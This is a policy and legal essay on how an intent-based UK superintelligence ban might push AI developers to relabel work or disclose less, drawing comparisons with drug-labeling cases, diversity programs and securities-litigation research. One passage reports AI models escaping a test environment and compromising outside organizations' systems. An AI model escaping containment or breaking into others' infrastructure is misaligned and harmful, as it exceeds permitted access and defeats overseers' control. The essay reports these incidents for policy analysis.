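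The draft is stricter about precursor skills. Under clause 5, "nominal or perfunctory" human involvement doesn't count when assessing whether an AI system can hack or manipulate people independently. Clause 6 has no similar rule. A court might refuse to accept a 15-second approval anyway, but defense lawyers would point out that Parliament included the rule in one clause and left it out of the next.

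OpenAI's current descriptions would give the company only a partial defense. OpenAI says of its research intern that "people still set our research priorities", which suggests that people control the agenda, but the AI might choose methods that nobody has approved. According to Help Net Security's *OpenAI just hit a milestone on the road to self-improving AI* (2026), people also had to intervene in more than half of the successful agent tasks that lasted four to eight hours. However, intervening when a task goes wrong doesn't show that anyone approved the plan beforehand.

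OpenAI's 2028 target would be harder to defend. In October 2025 Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, said the planned AI researcher could complete larger research projects autonomously. After a ban, OpenAI could instead announce an "AI research assistant that works from approved plans" and add an approval step to its software, though the system might be almost identical.

Anthropic says that humans supervise the work Claude leads. The supervisor might approve plans in advance or only review the results, and clause 6 would treat the two very differently. Anthropic could start saying that Claude "carries out" the work instead of leading it. It could also count work as led by Claude only when no person had approved the plan. The 26% figure would then fall even if Claude did the same work as before.

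Supporters of the ban would have reason to welcome some of these changes. A researcher who studied each plan and sometimes rejected one would give people real control over the process. But a company could call its process "human-directed" whether its researchers spent an hour on each approval or 15 seconds. Outsiders would need records of what the researchers did to tell the difference.

### Warnings, test results and computing records

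Prosecutors can prove the reckless offense by showing what a developer knew, without proving its intent. Under clause 8(4), the court must weigh any failure to act on "warnings, test results, or other indicators of risk".

Developers have recently disclosed some serious signs of risk. Mondaq's *Will The UK Change Its Course On AI Regulation?* (2026) reports that OpenAI disclosed in July 2026 that its models had escaped a controlled test environment and compromised the systems of Hugging Face, a site for sharing AI models. In response, Anthropic reviewed its own tests and found that its models had compromised the infrastructure of three organizations. Both disclosures concern hacking, one of the skills listed in the bill.

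Under clause 8(4), a warning counts against a developer only if the developer failed to act on it. A developer that stopped the tests and fixed the problem could cite its response as evidence of care, but one that made no changes would have given the prosecutor evidence of what it knew and when. Before a developer published, its lawyers would have to guess whether a court would consider its response adequate, and they might advise saying nothing. Other companies could then have less reason to look for similar problems, since Anthropic searched for problems of its own because OpenAI had disclosed one.

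Employees' remarks could also count as warnings. According to Mondaq's *AI Judgment Day On The Horizon, While UK Lawmakers Play Catch Up*, Evan Hubinger, who works on aligning Anthropic's models, posted that he and others "really do earnestly believe AI could kill all humans" and put the chance above 10% within the next decade. Anthropic would find it hard to claim that it had not been warned of the risk.

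Suleyman similarly admitted that nobody he had met, including AI developers and safety researchers, had a reassuring answer about how to guarantee that superintelligence is safe. In the same essay he argued that coordination between companies and governments starts with "a willingness to be open about vision", and gave this as his reason for publishing it. A cautious lawyer would probably have advised him to cut the admission, although it's one of the most useful parts of the essay for judging the danger.

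Publishing safety research might not help a developer much in court. Clause 8(4) gives credit for extra precautions, except those designed to manage the risks of developing ASI rather than to prevent its development. A plan for containing a superintelligent system would therefore earn little or no credit. It could even hurt the developer, because it suggests they expected to build such a system. Research on keeping hacking skills out of a model would be safer to publish, since it could help prevent ASI.

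The government could also use as evidence in a prosecution the registers that clause 12(7) requires the developer's suppliers to keep. A register must show how much computing power each customer uses, but it must show the customer's purpose only "so far as is known to the provider". The supplier has no explicit duty to ask for details, so it could record "model training" if that was all the customer told it. A supplier might prefer not to know more, because any suspicion of an offense would oblige it to report a valuable customer.

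The penalty for concealment might not apply to a customer that misled its supplier. Clause 19 covers people who provide false information under clauses 12 and 13, and under clause 12 the supplier reports to the government. The record of purposes is weaker still for companies such as Microsoft, Google and Meta, which run their own data centers. The government could designate them as suppliers, but any purpose they recorded for their own AI teams would come from inside the same company.

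The amount of computing power a company rents is harder to disguise than its reason for renting it. If a company that says it makes office assistants rents as much as the largest AI labs, an inspector has a reason to visit, whatever purpose the supplier has recorded.

### What existing laws would still require

A developer could legally stop its voluntary disclosures, but not its mandatory ones. The three most important disclosure laws are California's SB 53, in force since January 2026; New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect in January 2027; and the EU AI Act, whose duties for general-purpose models began to apply in August 2025.

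| Law | Developers covered | Information for the public | Information for the authorities | Closest thing to a stated aim |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| California's SB 53 | Those training models with more than 10²⁶ computing operations; most duties apply only above $500 million in annual revenue | A safety framework; a report on each new model, with summaries of catastrophic-risk assessments from large developers | Critical safety incidents, normally within 15 days; regular summaries of risks from large developers' internal use of their models | The model's intended uses |
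| New York's RAISE Act | Mainly large developers of the most advanced models | A safety framework, on lines similar to California's | Safety incidents within 72 hours; registration with a new state office | Nothing about the company's long-term goal |
| EU AI Act | Providers that place general-purpose models on the EU market; extra duties for models that pose systemic risk, presumed above 10²⁵ operations | A summary of the training data | Technical documentation on request; serious incidents involving systemic-risk models | The model's intended tasks and what its design optimizes for |

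None of the three laws requires a developer to state what it is ultimately trying to build. California's SB 53 requires a developer to publish the intended uses of each new model it releases, but it could truthfully list writing code and answering questions even if it regarded the model as a step toward superintelligence. The law also prohibits materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk and bars large developers from misleading the public about whether they follow their safety frameworks, but neither rule requires them to mention superintelligence.

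The EU also asks what a model is designed to optimize for, and the answer is more revealing. If a developer rewarded a model for improving other AI models, a regulator could learn something about the developer's aim even if the developer never stated it. But developers give this documentation to the authorities, not the public, and a British or American prosecutor would not automatically see it.

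Companies that sell nothing have to disclose the least. Safe Superintelligence has announced no product except superintelligence, so it probably earns far less than the $500 million a year above which California requires developers to publish a safety framework. The EU's duties generally begin when a company places a model on the market. Safe Superintelligence's website may therefore be one of the few places where the public can learn the company's aim, and the company could remove that information at any time.

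Incident reporting also has gaps. SB 53's definition of a critical safety incident covers certain cases of death, injury and catastrophic harm, and some in which a model deceives its developer to escape control. If an AI system broke into another company's computers without injuring anyone, the break-in might not qualify. When an incident does qualify, the developer reports it to the state but doesn't have to publish a full account.

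None of these laws requires a developer to publish how much of its AI research is done by AI systems. SB 53 comes closest by requiring developers to send summaries of the risks from internal use to California's emergency services office. Congress could go further. *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) cites a Politico report that Representative Lori Trahan was reworking her FRONTIER Act to include disclosure and audit requirements for recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems help to build new models with little human involvement. The new version would override only state laws that are less strict. It's still a proposal, and her Republican co-author had not agreed to the changes.

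### Which information the public could lose

The public would lose relatively little if developers stopped using the word "superintelligence", because they already use it for everything from medical software to an AI that improves itself. Their more specific statements, such as target dates, would be harder to replace. A target date lets outsiders ask whether a company is ahead of schedule and whether its safety work is keeping up. OpenAI has no legal duty to publish one, and under clause 14 the date would be strong evidence of a prohibited objective.

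Figures such as Anthropic's 26% would be at similar risk, and they may be more valuable because they show how fast research is being automated while there is still time to respond. Few people outside a company could estimate these figures, so if the company stopped publishing them, legislators would have to rely on leaks, inspections or a new reporting law.

The public could also lose candid estimates of danger and detailed accounts of what went wrong in tests. Under the UK bill, these disclosures would create legal risk mainly through the reckless offense, so they would be less risky under a ban based only on capability. Companies might still publish safety frameworks that describe risks in general terms, but an employee who put the chance of disaster above 10% would have a reason to keep that estimate private.

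Developers would probably cut back least on publishing test results that show what a finished model can do. Customers want these results, and California requires large developers to summarize their assessments of catastrophic risk when they release a new model. But the public couldn't learn from these results whether a model that is good at AI research is already helping to build its successor.

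## How firms have relabeled products and programs under purpose-based laws

Under American law, whether a product counts as a drug depends largely on what its seller intends people to do with it. Many sellers have therefore tried to escape regulation by describing their products as something else, usually without changing the products. An intent-based ban would give AI developers the same option.

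### How a claim can turn honey into a drug

Under the Federal Food, Drug, and Cosmetic Act, a product is a drug if its seller intends it to treat disease or to affect the body's structure or functions. Nobody may sell a new drug without approval from the Food and Drug Administration (FDA). In a 1963 case, a court held that ordinary honey was a drug because its seller promoted it as a cure for various diseases, though the same honey with a plain label would have been food.

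A honey seller who deletes an unlawful claim has fixed the problem, because the claim was the only thing wrong. Relabeling cocaine substitutes as incense leaves the product just as dangerous. An AI developer that stops using the word "superintelligence" is more like the incense seller, because the system poses the danger however the developer describes it.

FDA wrote its rule on intended use, 21 CFR 201.128, with the incense seller in mind. The rule defines intended use as the "objective intent" of those responsible for a product's labeling, meaning the intent an outsider would infer from the evidence. The current text, published in the Federal Register (2021), lists as evidence what the sellers say, how they designed or composed the product, and the circumstances in which they distribute it.

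The 2021 amendment also removed a provision that required a manufacturer to provide adequate labeling for another purpose if it knew buyers would use its product that way. According to FDA Law Blog's *The 6-Year Saga Finally Ends* (2021), the provision seemed to make companies responsible for off-label use (doctors prescribing an approved drug for an unapproved purpose) just for knowing about it. FDA can still treat knowledge as evidence of intent, but it can't infer that a company intends a new use for an approved drug solely because the company knows that doctors prescribe it that way.

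Law firms that advise drug companies remained concerned. Sidley's *Four Ways FDA's New Intended Use Regulations* (2021) argues that the amendment replaced a standard based mainly on claims with a "potentially standardless" test of relevance. FDA had already rejected similar criticism when it published the amendment in August 2021, writing that it had held for decades that any relevant evidence could count toward intended use, and that the rule had mentioned the circumstances of distribution since 1952.

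Both sides have some support in the case law. According to The National Law Review, courts have, with very limited exceptions, determined intended use from manufacturers' claims. FDA says that very few courts, if any, have refused to consider other evidence because it wasn't promotional. Both statements can be true, since a prosecutor who has an advertisement that openly states the intended use will rely on it. In 2000, the Supreme Court left open whether claims are necessary, although four dissenting justices pointed out that the statute uses the word "intended", not "claimed".

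The cases that FDA collected in the Federal Register show what can replace a missing claim:

- **Customers.** A glove manufacturer argued that it didn't intend its gloves for medical procedures. Its only customer, the US government, bought them solely for medical use, and the court found the evidence of medical intent overwhelming.
- **Design.** If a manufacturer sizes a stent for one part of the body and labels it for another, FDA may treat the size as evidence of the real use.
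- **Setting.** In a 2001 case, the government alleged that the defendants had sold balloons of laughing gas in the parking lot at a rock concert. The judge said that the lack of any label might strengthen the evidence of intent, because buyers and sellers understood each other without one.
- **Internal records.** Prosecutors have used shipping orders, marketing memoranda and statements from training sessions.

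Regulators can treat relabeling itself as evidence of a product's purpose. In a 2012 letter about an imported product, FDA cited a pattern of changes to the importer's website and blog. The importer had deleted references to the amount of a psychoactive ingredient, and FDA treated the deletions as an attempt to conceal the product's purpose.

If a company gives doctors specific safety warnings to protect patients who are already receiving a drug for an unapproved use, FDA does not consider those warnings relevant to the drug's intended use. Without this exception, a company would have a reason to keep quiet about a danger it had discovered.

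Some companies objected that the rule punished truthful speech. In response, FDA cites *Wisconsin v. Mitchell*, a 1993 case in which the Supreme Court allowed the government to use speech as evidence of intent. Several courts have since applied that reasoning to drug claims. They would probably also apply it if an American AI developer challenged the use of its public statements as evidence.

### Peptide sellers and "research use only"

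Relabeling is most active today in the market for peptides, short chains of amino acids that include several popular weight-loss drugs. The FDA has not approved retatrutide, which the drug company Eli Lilly is still testing, but dozens of websites sell it in vials marked "for research use only", suggesting that the buyer is a laboratory. The research director of LegitScript, a company that monitors online sellers, says the number of companies really selling these products for research is "incredibly small".

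FDA rejected the label in a warning letter of August 24, 2026, *Royal Peptides LLC* (2026). The Florida company had marked its products "for research use only" and "not for human or animal consumption", but FDA concluded from the company's website that seven of them were unapproved drugs. On one page, the company claimed that tirzepatide, another weight-loss drug, "reduces appetite and cravings" and praised the convenience of a weekly injection, a benefit to someone taking the drug rather than studying it in a lab. The company also sold sterile water for mixing injections alongside a "peptide guide" and a "peptide calculator". FDA wrote that together these gave customers the means to prepare an injectable drug.

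Royal Peptides had relabeled some pages more thoroughly than others. It described semaglutide (the active ingredient in Ozempic) only as a product that "may be examined in research involving metabolic signaling". FDA also quoted that sentence as evidence, though it would look weak without the weight-loss claims elsewhere on the site. The company could hardly have removed every such claim, because customers who want to lose weight need some way to learn which vial to buy.

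Other sellers have changed the name of the drug. Pharma Now (2026) describes an FDA letter to Peptide Partners, which sold products called "GLP-1 S", "GLP-2 T" and "GLP-3 Reta". FDA still treated them as unapproved drugs, citing claims about bone health and metabolism on the company's website. In June, FDA rejected another seller's "research use only" label in a footnote to its letter *Wholesale Peptide* (2026).

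A warning letter states the agency's opinion and imposes no penalty, and many sellers seem undeterred. Whoriskey (2026), in *The “Miracle Drug” and the Peptide Craze Breaking the FDA*, checked the 14 companies that had received letters since December 2024 after selling retatrutide and advertising its benefits. As of May 2026, 11 of them still advertised retatrutide or other unapproved peptides, and eight still sold retatrutide. A month after Pink Pony Peptides received its letter, a woman associated with the company told customers in a TikTok video that it was "still in action".

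Whoriskey wrote the report for Public Citizen, a consumer group that wants tougher enforcement, but anyone could have checked the same websites. The sample is small and includes only companies that FDA had warned. By some estimates, more than 100 companies sell retatrutide, so most sellers had not received even a warning letter.

Some of these companies also leave it to others to promote the use they disclaim. They state on their websites that the product isn't for humans, while influencers who work as their sales affiliates show followers how to inject it and link to the site.

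When prosecutors do act, the label can count against the seller. In 2019, the Justice Department prosecuted the owners of All American Peptides, and the indictment described their research disclaimers as false statements meant to avoid FDA's scrutiny. After a 2022 FDA warning letter, Paradigm Peptides changed its account of its business within days, saying that its products were not for human use. FDA sent another letter two years later, but prosecutors did not charge the company over its conduct until October 2025, about three years after the first letter.

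Juries have also rejected sellers' labels. In *United States v. Dessart*, a man sold steroids and the active ingredients of drugs such as Viagra through a website that described them as "for research only". The judge told the jurors that they weren't bound by the seller's claims and should decide what a reasonable person would conclude from all the relevant information. They convicted him on all 23 counts.

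These cases probably make relabeling look less effective than it is. FDA can quote a company's weight-loss claims only if the company published them. A seller who relabeled every page, answered no questions and found customers by word of mouth would be much less likely to appear in a warning letter or court report.

### "Not for human consumption" and the McFadden case

Sellers of synthetic drugs printed a similar label, "not for human consumption," on their packets to avoid the Controlled Substance Analogue Enforcement Act of 1986. The act covers chemicals that are "substantially similar" to a banned drug in structure and effect, and was meant to stop chemists from escaping the law by altering a molecule slightly. But it treats an analogue as a controlled substance only if it is intended for human consumption.

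Stephen McFadden sold "bath salts" under names such as "Alpha", "No Speed" and "Up". His labels used the act's wording, according to a case summary from publicdefenders.us, and some stated that the product did not contain various compounds or their analogues. He had also compared the products to cocaine and methamphetamine, which contradicted the labels and suggested that he knew what effect the products had.

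A jury convicted McFadden in 2013, and the appeals court upheld the verdict. JURIST's *Supreme Court rules prosecutors must prove dealers knew synthetic drugs were illegal* (2015) explains that the appeals court thought it was enough that he intended people to consume the bath salts. The Supreme Court disagreed, unanimously according to SCOTUSblog's *McFadden v. United States*, and sent the case back for the lower court to decide whether the mistake had affected the outcome.

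*SCOTUS clarifies the knowledge requirement* (Wisconsin State Public Defender, 2015) describes two ways prosecutors can now prove what a defendant knew. They can show that he knew the substance was controlled under one of the two federal drug statutes, or that he knew the specific features that make it an analogue, even if he had never heard of the law.

Suppose a dealer knows that his powder has nearly the same structure and effect as a banned stimulant but sincerely believes it is legal. He is guilty because he knows about those similarities. A second dealer knows that his customers snort the powder but knows nothing else about it, including whether it is legal. He isn't guilty under this statute, though he would be under the appeals court's test.

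The label gives neither dealer much protection. But the Supreme Court's decision made the mental element harder to prove, which gives sellers another reason to avoid learning or recording what they are selling. The Court partly offset this by noting that prosecutors can prove knowledge indirectly, such as from a defendant's concealment or evasive behavior toward the police. A misleading label might be part of that evidence.

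Prosecutors can sometimes avoid questions of chemistry by charging the seller under the food and drug law. The owner and employees of Last Place on Earth, a shop in Duluth, Minnesota, sold synthetic marijuana labeled as incense or potpourri and "not for human consumption", though they knew customers bought it as a drug. A jury convicted all of them of distributing misbranded drugs, and in 2016 an appeals court upheld the FDA's authority over the products.

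### How the UK made the label matter less

British shops sold similar products as "plant food" and "research chemicals" until the Psychoactive Substances Act 2016, which made such labels less useful as a defence. The Act banned the supply of almost any substance capable of producing a psychoactive effect, with exceptions such as alcohol, caffeine and medicines, so prosecutors no longer had to match a chemical to a list. It also reduced what they had to prove about the seller's state of mind regarding how the buyer would use the substance.

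Under section 5 of the Psychoactive Substances Act, quoted in *Supplying, or offering to supply, a psychoactive substance*, a supplier is guilty only if they know that the substance is likely to be consumed for its psychoactive effects, or are "reckless as to whether" it is. A prosecutor doesn't have to show that the supplier wanted anyone to consume it. The government's explanatory notes to the *Psychoactive Substances Act 2016* (2016) state that the recklessness test would stop a shopkeeper from escaping liability by pointing to a label such as "plant food" or "not for human consumption".

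The act uses different standards for different facts. The supplier need only have had reason to suspect that the substance was psychoactive. But recklessness about whether people would consume it requires that the supplier was aware of the risk and unreasonably took it. If an honest garden shop's fertilizer turned out to be psychoactive, the shop might be found to have had reason to suspect this, but it would commit no offense if it had no idea that anyone would swallow the product.

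Open sales fell sharply. The Home Office's *Review of the Psychoactive Substances Act 2016* identified 332 retailers that had closed or stopped selling these drugs. The review also found that prices rose, availability fell, and police made 492 arrests by the end of 2016, according to a summary in the United Nations Office on Drugs and Crime's *Changes in the NPS market since the Psychoactive Substances Act 2016* (2018).

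Part of the trade moved to street dealers, who don't need labels. The Pharmaceutical Journal's *Sales of ‘legal highs’ move to streets following head shop closures* reports that the dealers sold the drugs at higher prices and potency, and that the UK remained one of Europe's leading sources for them on the dark web. The act therefore changed what many shops did as well as what they printed, but it also pushed some of the trade out of sight.

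The recklessness test was only part of the reason for the closures. The broad definition of a psychoactive substance also removed the sellers' other main defense, that the particular chemical was still legal. The threat of up to seven years in prison would have persuaded some shopkeepers to close whatever state of mind prosecutors had to prove.

### Diversity programs and research grants

Since 2025, American companies and universities have had a reason to relabel diversity programs they once advertised. In January of that year, President Trump signed an executive order telling federal agencies to require contractors and grant recipients to certify that they operate no diversity programs that violate anti-discrimination law. A false certification could make them liable under the False Claims Act for several times the government's losses.

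A company that reserves jobs for one race breaks the law whatever it calls the program, while advertising vacancies more widely is generally legal. The order did not make the word "diversity" illegal, but the word can attract an investigator, so a lawyer may advise removing it from lawful and unlawful programs alike.

The retailer Target announced changes to both its practices and its wording that same month. It ended its three-year diversity goals and stopped taking part in outside diversity surveys. It also renamed its "Supplier Diversity" team "Supplier Engagement". An outsider would need to compare which suppliers the team approached before and after the renaming to know how much it meant.

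Word counts in annual reports can't show whether companies ended their diversity programs or only stopped mentioning them. Suppose 100 companies mention their programs one year and only 40 do the next. If 15 of the other 60 closed their programs and 45 just stopped mentioning them, mentions would fall by 60% but the number of programs would fall by only 15%. Mentions would also fall by 60% if all 60 companies had closed their programs. Hiring data, budgets and job descriptions could distinguish the two cases, but companies have a reason to publish less of these as well.

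Researchers who seek grants have an even stronger incentive to change their wording. In early 2025, staff at the National Science Foundation, which funds much of America's basic research, searched its grants for terms associated with diversity, including "women" and "bias". Many of these terms also have ordinary scientific meanings. A statistician writing about bias in an estimate might call it "systematic error" to keep a grant out of the search results, without changing the research.

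A keyword search therefore encourages innocent people to relabel too, which makes it harder to spot anyone who is hiding a program. The FDA's approach has less of this effect, because a company that genuinely sells laboratory chemicals to laboratories can prove it with its customer list.

The government has tried to determine the purpose behind new labels. In July 2025, the Justice Department warned recipients of federal funds that neutral-sounding criteria such as "lived experience" could be unlawful if an organization used them as substitutes for race or sex. The FDA treats "research use only" labels similarly, but the Justice Department's approach requires an investigator to work out why an organization chose the criterion.

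### What carries over to AI developers

Relabeling would probably protect an AI developer early in a project better than it protects a peptide seller. Scientists know what semaglutide does to the body, so a seller who calls it a research chemical is contradicting a well-established fact. Drug prosecutors can usually rely on such facts, but AI prosecutors would lack that advantage because a half-trained model could still serve many purposes.

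For an AI model, training is the nearest equivalent to a drug's composition. If a developer says it is building an office assistant but rewards the model for designing better AI systems, a court could treat the reward as evidence of intent, as FDA does with an oddly sized stent. This evidence gets stronger as the project advances. But many rewards have two plausible purposes, since a reward for writing good code could help build either an office assistant or a system that designs better AI.

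A recklessness standard would help prosecutors less against AI developers than it did against British drug shops. A shopkeeper doesn't need expertise to see that people buying small, expensive packets of "plant food" don't plan to use it on plants. But experts disagree about whether a particular training run creates a substantial risk of superintelligence, and a developer could call several of them in its defense. This may be why the UK superintelligence bill lets a court presume a substantial risk when the work improves certain listed skills. The bill also covers developers who never considered the risk, whereas the Psychoactive Substances Act requires a supplier to have been aware that somebody might consume the product.

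The McFadden decision suggests another limit on relabeling. If American courts read a superintelligence ban the same way, a developer could be guilty because it knew what its system could do, even if it sincerely believed that the system didn't count as superintelligence. Renaming the project would not remove that knowledge. But this reasoning works best for a finished system with known features, and would help a prosecutor much less with a charge of attempt.

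AI bans and drug laws would differ more in enforcement than in legal substance. The FDA sent 14 letters to retatrutide sellers in about a year and a half, while perhaps 100 companies sold the drug and a closed website could reopen under another name. Only a few companies can afford to train the most advanced AI models, so an agency with the same capacity could investigate all of them, although each investigation would take far longer and the agency would face much better lawyers. A large laboratory also could not easily hide its work as street drug dealers do, because its data centers need enormous amounts of electricity. It could more plausibly move the work to another country.

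Peptide sellers also put the disclaimer on the vial from the beginning, so there is often no honest earlier version to compare it with. The large AI developers have a public record of speeches, essays and target dates going back years. If Northern Labs replaced "superintelligence" with "scientific assistant" the week a ban took effect, a prosecutor could compare the two descriptions and then check what else had changed. If the company had canceled its largest training run and moved the team to other work, the new description would probably be true.

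A developer that had really given up its old aim would need to show it. The drug cases suggest that a court would be persuaded by evidence of who uses the product, how the company designed it, and what its employees tell each other. The company's own statement that its purpose has changed would carry little weight alone, as in the Paradigm Peptides case.

A false label is harder to maintain when more people are involved. A peptide seller may have two managers, while a leading AI laboratory has thousands of employees. Many of them would notice if the mission statement changed but their work did not, and any of them could testify. A large company also can't change its vocabulary without telling employees to do so, and a memo instructing engineers to stop writing "superintelligence" could be as damaging as the website edits that the FDA cited in 2012.

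Engineers may not need to be told the final goal, however. A manager can ask a team to double a model's score on AI research tasks without mentioning what the company hopes to build in ten years. Under clause 14 of the UK draft, that narrower target might itself be a prohibited objective, so prosecutors could still use the instruction as evidence to convict the company. Under a law that covered only superintelligence, they would have to connect hundreds of such instructions to an aim that only a few executives had discussed, perhaps without taking notes.

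## How liability has changed what firms disclose and record

A company that relabels its work still publishes a description that investigators can check. Investigators have much less evidence if the company stops publishing forecasts, deletes its messages or never runs a test. American securities, antitrust and patent law have each given companies a reason to do one of these things, but the threat of a securities lawsuit has often made companies disclose more.

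### Why companies warn shareholders of bad news

When a public company's share price collapses, shareholders who bought at the higher price often sue, claiming that managers misled them. The risk of a suit gives managers a reason to forecast less, because shareholders can cite an optimistic forecast, and to reveal bad news sooner, because shareholders can complain that managers hid it.

*Why Firms Voluntarily Disclose Bad News* (Skinner, 1994) examined 93 randomly chosen NASDAQ companies from 1981 to 1990. On average, they volunteered information about their earnings only once for every ten quarterly earnings announcements. But they disclosed large negative surprises before the announcement 25% of the time, compared with only 6% for large positive ones. Skinner attributed the difference to managers' fear of lawsuits.

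An early warning can reduce a company's liability because fewer people buy shares at the inflated price. Suppose bad news will cut a share price from $50 to $30, and investors buy a million shares a week. Announcing the news eight weeks early spares the buyers of eight million shares a loss of $20 each, or $160 million in total.

Most companies in Skinner's sample that faced large negative surprises still gave no warning. Billings and Cedergren (2015), in *Strategic Silence, Insider Selling and Litigation Risk*, found almost the same rate in the decade after October 2000, when 74% of companies about to report disappointing earnings stayed silent. Managers who sold more of their own shares were less likely to warn, which suggests some kept quiet to sell at a better price. Their silence and sales each increased the risk of a lawsuit.

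*Earnings Disclosures and Stockholder Lawsuits* (Skinner, 1997) found that voluntary disclosures were more common in quarters that led to litigation. This does not show that the disclosures caused the lawsuits, because very bad news makes both more likely.

### What companies stop saying after a lawsuit

Companies seem to become more guarded after a lawsuit. Rogers and Van Buskirk (2008), in *Shareholder Litigation and Changes in Disclosure Behavior*, studied 827 shareholder class actions over disclosure, filed between 1996 and 2005. Afterwards, the companies were less likely to hold earnings calls or issue forecasts. The forecasts they did issue covered shorter periods, gave wider ranges and were less likely to include numbers. These forecasts were no less accurate than before, so managers had probably become less willing, rather than less able, to make them.

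*Does litigation change managers' beliefs about the value of voluntarily disclosing bad news?* (Billings and colleagues, 2021) examines good and bad news separately. It compares companies' forecasts in the eight quarters before and after 654 lawsuits filed between 2001 and 2015.

| Type of forecast | Average per quarter before the lawsuit | Average per quarter after | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Below analysts' expectations | 0.495 | 0.635 | +28% |
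| In line with expectations | 0.908 | 0.835 | −8% |
| Above expectations | 0.448 | 0.356 | −21% |

The total number of forecasts hardly changed, so a count alone would not show the shift from good news to bad. Managers also gave their warnings about five days earlier on average.

These averages partly reflect the companies' worsening finances, which gave them more bad news to report. In the year after the lawsuit, their shares lost about 1%, while those of similar companies that had avoided a lawsuit gained 17.5%. But Billings and colleagues found the same pattern when they compared the two groups and controlled for other differences.

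The shareholders' complaints help explain this. In 43% of the lawsuits, shareholders alleged that managers had given no warning, and in the rest that the warnings were inadequate. A manager who read such a complaint would learn that both optimism and silence could lead to a lawsuit.

### What happened when the law changed

Changes in the law provide better evidence than comparisons between companies, because companies that attract lawsuits differ from others in many ways. The first major change was the Private Securities Litigation Reform Act of 1995, which Congress passed partly because it believed that fear of lawsuits had kept managers from speaking openly. The act created a safe harbor (a rule that protects certain conduct from liability) for forecasts and other forward-looking statements. *Adding Meaning to "Meaningful Cautionary Statements"* (2012) explains that a company is protected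 if the statement was immaterial, if it came with meaningful cautions, or if the company did not actually know it was false.

*The Impact of Securities Litigation Reform on the Disclosure of Forward-Looking Information* (Johnson, Kasznik and Nelson, 2001) studied 523 computer and pharmaceutical companies. After the act, more of them issued forecasts, the average number of forecasts rose, and the forecasts remained as accurate as before. Stanford Business School (1998) described an early version of the study, which compared forecasts from 1994 and 1996. Disclosure rose most among the companies at greatest risk of a lawsuit, which suggests that the act caused at least part of the increase, although technology companies also had other reasons to talk about their future in those years.

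Another part of the act made some public statements legally riskier. Before shareholders could demand a company's internal documents, they now had to identify each misleading statement and give strong grounds for believing that the company had the required state of mind. They therefore had to rely more on what the company had said publicly. In *The Risks of Disclosure* (CLS Blue Sky Blog, 2015), three accounting professors report that after 1995, companies that had issued more press releases and held more conference calls were less likely to get a lawsuit dismissed. They found no such relationship before the act. Forward-looking statements, by contrast, improved a company's chances of dismissal.

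A prosecutor enforcing an intent-based ban would have an advantage over these shareholders if inspectors could demand a developer's documents. But if the government needed some evidence of a prohibited aim before it could investigate, a developer that had spoken publicly about its aims would be the easiest to investigate.

In 1999, a federal appeals court ruled that shareholders bringing securities cases in California and eight other western states had to show facts strongly suggesting "deliberate" recklessness. Ordinary recklessness was enough elsewhere. The number of class actions fell 50% more in those states than in the rest of the country, according to the American Accounting Association's *Company lawsuit risk may be disagreeable to its execs but benefits investors* (2019).

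Companies in the western states then disclosed less. The association describes a study that compared 467 of them with 467 similar companies elsewhere over the four years before and after the ruling. The two groups had been about equally likely to issue a forecast, but the western companies became about 6% less likely to do so. Three years after the ruling, they averaged 2.5 forecasts a year, compared with 3.5 for the others. After the Supreme Court set a more uniform national standard in 2007, the western companies became more likely to issue forecasts again. The researchers also found fewer forecasts in Nevada after a 2001 state law reduced the risk of litigation.

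Most of the forecasts that companies stopped issuing after the 1999 ruling concerned bad news. Managers had less reason to warn anyone once they had less to fear from lawsuits. Dong and Zhang (2019) also found that disclosure in the western states rose and fell with the risk of litigation, especially when companies had bad news. But a higher risk of litigation didn't improve every kind of disclosure. Ganguly, Ganguly and colleagues (2019), in *Shareholder Litigation Risk and Readability of Corporate Financial Disclosures*, found that western companies' financial disclosures became easier to read after a ruling there reduced that risk.

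A 2010 Supreme Court decision prevented investors who had bought shares on foreign exchanges from claiming compensation in American courts. This made lawsuits less costly for foreign companies that also listed their shares in the United States. In *Private Litigation Costs and Voluntary Disclosure*, Naughton, Rusticus and colleagues (2019) found that these companies then disclosed less news, both good and bad.

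The strongest contrary evidence comes from derivative lawsuits, in which shareholders sue managers on the company's behalf. Between 1989 and 2005, 23 states began requiring shareholders to ask the board for permission first, which boards rarely give because most of their members are usually defendants. These lawsuits fell by about a third, and companies then issued more forecasts of both good and bad news, according to *Shareholder litigation and corporate disclosure* (Bourveau, Lou and Wang, 2018). The increase was concentrated in companies with a higher risk of such lawsuits and in those whose future was harder to predict, where an honest forecast could easily look misleading later.

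This result may be more relevant to AI developers than its minority status suggests, because they also face great uncertainty. A chief executive who predicts superintelligence by 2030 can't know how a court in 2029 will interpret that prediction.

*Economic effects of litigation risk on corporate disclosure and innovation* (Schantl and Wagenhofer, 2023) offers an explanation for the mixed results. In the model, the threat of a penalty makes managers reveal very bad news. But investors pay more for a silent company's shares when they expect compensation after a successful lawsuit, which encourages managers to hide mildly bad news. Reducing the risk of a lawsuit weakens both effects, so total disclosure can rise or fall.

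Managers in the model also hide extremely bad news, because the gain from hiding it exceeds the penalty. A developer whose survival depended on one dangerous AI system might do the same.

The threat of class actions seems to make firms disclose more, mainly bad news, while protecting forecasts from liability makes them issue more forecasts. Both can be true because the safe harbor made it safer to speak without making it much safer to hide bad news. The 1999 ruling made both speaking and hiding bad news safer. The findings on derivative lawsuits are harder to explain this way, but those lawsuits can punish many kinds of misconduct besides withholding information.

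### Google's deleted chats

From 2008, Google's internal chat system deleted most messages after 24 hours unless someone in the conversation had turned history on, so employees could discuss sensitive subjects without leaving a lasting record. American companies must generally preserve relevant evidence once they expect a lawsuit, but Google left employees to decide which chats to save. The federal government sued the company over its search business in October 2020, and Google didn't turn off automatic deletion for the employees concerned until February 2023.

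Google also trained employees to be careful about what they wrote. In its "Communicate with Care" guidance, it told them to include a lawyer in sensitive messages and ask for advice, which might allow the company to withhold those messages as legally privileged. It also trained its search team to avoid terms such as "market share" and "dominance".

The consequences differed between courts. In 2023, Judge James Donato found that Google had intended to keep chats out of litigation over its app store. In the case brought by Epic Games, the maker of Fortnite, he told the jury it could infer that the missing chats would have been unfavorable to Google. The jury decided every claim in Epic's favor, although it is not publicly known how much the missing chats influenced the verdict.

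In the government's search case, Judge Amit Mehta ruled in August 2024 that Google had illegally maintained a monopoly. He strongly criticized the company's efforts to avoid leaving a paper trail, and noted that the case lacked the blunt internal messages found in earlier monopoly cases. But he imposed no sanctions for the missing chats, because sanctions would not have changed his decision on liability. He warned that Google might not avoid them in its next case.

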